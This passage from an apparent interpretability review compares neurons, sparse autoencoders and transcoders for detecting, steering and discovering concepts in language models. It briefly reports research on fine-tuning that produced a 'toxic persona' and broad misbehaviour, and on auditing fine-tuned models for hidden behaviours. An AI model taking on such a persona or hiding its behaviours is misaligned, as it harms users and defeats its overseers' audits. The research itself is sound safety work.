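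AI agents also wrote a description of each neuron. A judge model used the descriptions to tell activating passages from random text with 95% accuracy, but random text makes this test easy, as it does for SAE features. In a harder test, Tigges and colleagues replaced a neuron's strong activations with values simulated from its description. This undid 73% of the damage from ablating the neuron, where 100% is the most that such a replacement could undo.

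*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* measured sparsity in only one model. To see whether the result holds more widely, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) tested 23 open models, allowing the same 2.9% rise in loss. Among the Gemma 3 models, the share of neurons needed on each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons as the smallest, so the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000.

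For the 62 layers of Gemma 3 27B, that is about 4,600 neurons per layer on each token. The SAEs that Google recommends for most uses of Gemma 3 4B have 30 to 60 active features per token. The two figures come from different models and reflect different amounts of allowed damage to the predictions, so they don't give an exact ratio. They do show that even if each neuron is readable, explaining a whole layer may take thousands of them.

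Neurons in mixture-of-experts models may also look more selective than they are. In two such models, inneratom-ai grouped tokens with a standard clustering method instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective on those groups as on the router's. Much of the apparent selectivity therefore came from showing each neuron a narrow set of tokens. This test did not include Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token.

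A neuron that looks polysemantic from its inputs can have a single effect on the output. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct that promotes "John" in two unrelated questions, one about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and one about who wrote a Gospel. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or less of the cases they sampled. This figure doesn't measure how often a neuron contributes one concept in some texts and an unrelated one in others.

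The case for reading neurons directly is thus much better than in 2023, at least for strong activations in large models. A useful next experiment would repeat the blind rating on neurons and SAE features from one current model, using texts from the same parts of the activation range for both.

### Detecting and steering known concepts

A researcher who has labelled examples of a concept can train a linear probe on the activation vectors. The SAE's features are computed from the same vectors, so they can't contain information that the vectors lack. They could still help if a few of them match the concept, because a classifier with few inputs is less likely to overfit when labels are scarce or unreliable.

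*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compared probes on SAE features with ordinary baselines on 113 classification datasets, including conditions with few labels, unbalanced classes, incorrect labels and a shift between training and test data. SAE probes won on some datasets, but adding them to the baselines did not improve overall performance when the best method for each dataset was chosen using validation data.

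Shabalin and Piotrowski extended this benchmark to neurons. They kept only the strongest neuron activations and compared them with eight transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models. Neurons matched or beat the transcoder overall in every model, and the tasks on which transcoders won were consistently about word pairs.

In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported similarly disappointing results on a more practical task, detecting harmful intent in users' requests. A linear probe on the residual stream worked almost perfectly, even on kinds of requests absent from its training data. Probes restricted to a few SAE features did clearly worse on the unfamiliar requests. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap. The team lowered the priority of SAE research, although it released Gemma Scope 2 that December.

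Neurons don't usually beat trained probes either. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, selected neurons for detecting harmful text without using labels. They used the passages that activate each neuron, automated descriptions, and estimates of each neuron's contribution to the output. The selected neurons usually did worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples, but they generally did better than keyword or similarity search, so they are a reasonable choice when no labels exist.

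AxBench made a similar comparison for steering in 2025, using 500 concepts and two sizes of Gemma 2. Asking for the concept in the prompt worked best, followed by fine-tuning. SAE features did worse than both, and worse than a direction calculated as the average activation on texts with the concept minus the average on texts without it. Selecting features by their output score, as Arad and colleagues did, narrows the gap considerably but doesn't match prompting.

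Shone and Dunlap found that neuron output vectors steered open models about as well as trained methods. A neuron's output vector is a column of W_down, so using it requires no training. Effectiveness alone therefore doesn't justify steering with an SAE. One reason to do so is to test a feature's role in the model, which prompting would not test, as in the ablation and clamping experiments described earlier.

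### Discovering unknown concepts

In each of these negative results, the researcher chose the concept in advance. Peng, Movva and colleagues based their 2025 reply, *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts*, on this point. A probe can only find what someone has labelled, whereas an SAE produces a list of candidate concepts without needing labels, so it can show a researcher something that nobody thought to look for. On this view, losing to a probe in classification is not a failure, because SAEs are better suited to discovery.

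OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* used an SAE to study why fine-tuning a model on bad advice in a narrow area can make it behave badly in unrelated conversations. The researchers compared the activity of SAE features before and after such fine-tuning, then tested the features that had changed most. One corresponded to a "toxic persona". Strengthening it in the original model produced similar bad behaviour, and suppressing it in the fine-tuned model reduced that behaviour. To train a probe for a toxic persona, the researchers would have had to suspect one first.

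However, this argument supports unsupervised methods in general, and neurons are also available without labels. Shone and Dunlap compared the neurons of fine-tuned models with those of the original models and found that the comparison helped an auditor uncover hidden behaviours. To show that an SAE is worth training for discovery, researchers need to compare what people find using it with what they find by searching neurons for the same amount of time.

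An SAE is most likely to outperform individual neurons and simpler methods when a concept is rare and specific, or spread over several polysemantic neurons. Its features also need more checking. A feature that appears in only one training run may still describe a real pattern in the text, but showing that the model uses it requires interventions on new examples.

### Which method to use

The right-hand column gives the circumstances in which a learned dictionary is worth the extra work.

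| Task | Start with | Use an SAE or transcoder when |
|---|---|---|
| Detect a known concept, with labels | Linear probe | You need to find out which narrower concepts the probe relies on |
| Detect a known concept, without labels | Neurons chosen by examples and output | The concept is a specific phrase or no neuron matches it |
| Make the model write about a topic | Prompt, then fine-tuning or a difference of averages | You are testing the role of a particular feature |
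| Explain a prediction in one MLP layer | Neurons ranked with RelP | The important neurons are polysemantic or too numerous to read |
| Trace a computation through several layers | Neurons, especially in later layers | A transcoder gives a shorter account that survives edits to the real model |
| Find unknown concepts | Neurons whose activity differs between models or texts | Rare concepts or combinations of neurons matter |

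Shabalin and Piotrowski advise against training a transcoder with fewer than four times as many features as the layer has neurons. Mixture-of-experts models have so many neurons that they consider this minimum a practical reason to avoid transcoders for those models altogether. They also recommend initializing the encoder rows to neuron directions plus a little noise, which made training faster and left fewer dead features. This initialization builds in the alignment with neurons that they otherwise measured, so a high share of neuron features after such training is no longer evidence that the method found them.

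The recommended comparison between a dictionary and neurons keeps about 64 of the strongest neuron activations per token and treats each sign as a separate unit. Separating the signs is unnecessary in GPT-2 small because all large activations are positive. A researcher can read the top neurons for a behaviour in an afternoon, before training an SAE with 98,304 features, which takes about 10 GPU hours. If a few neurons predict and control the behaviour on new prompts, there is little left for an SAE to explain. If the important neurons each respond to several things, their activations on those prompts provide a first test of the SAE, whose features should respond to those things separately.
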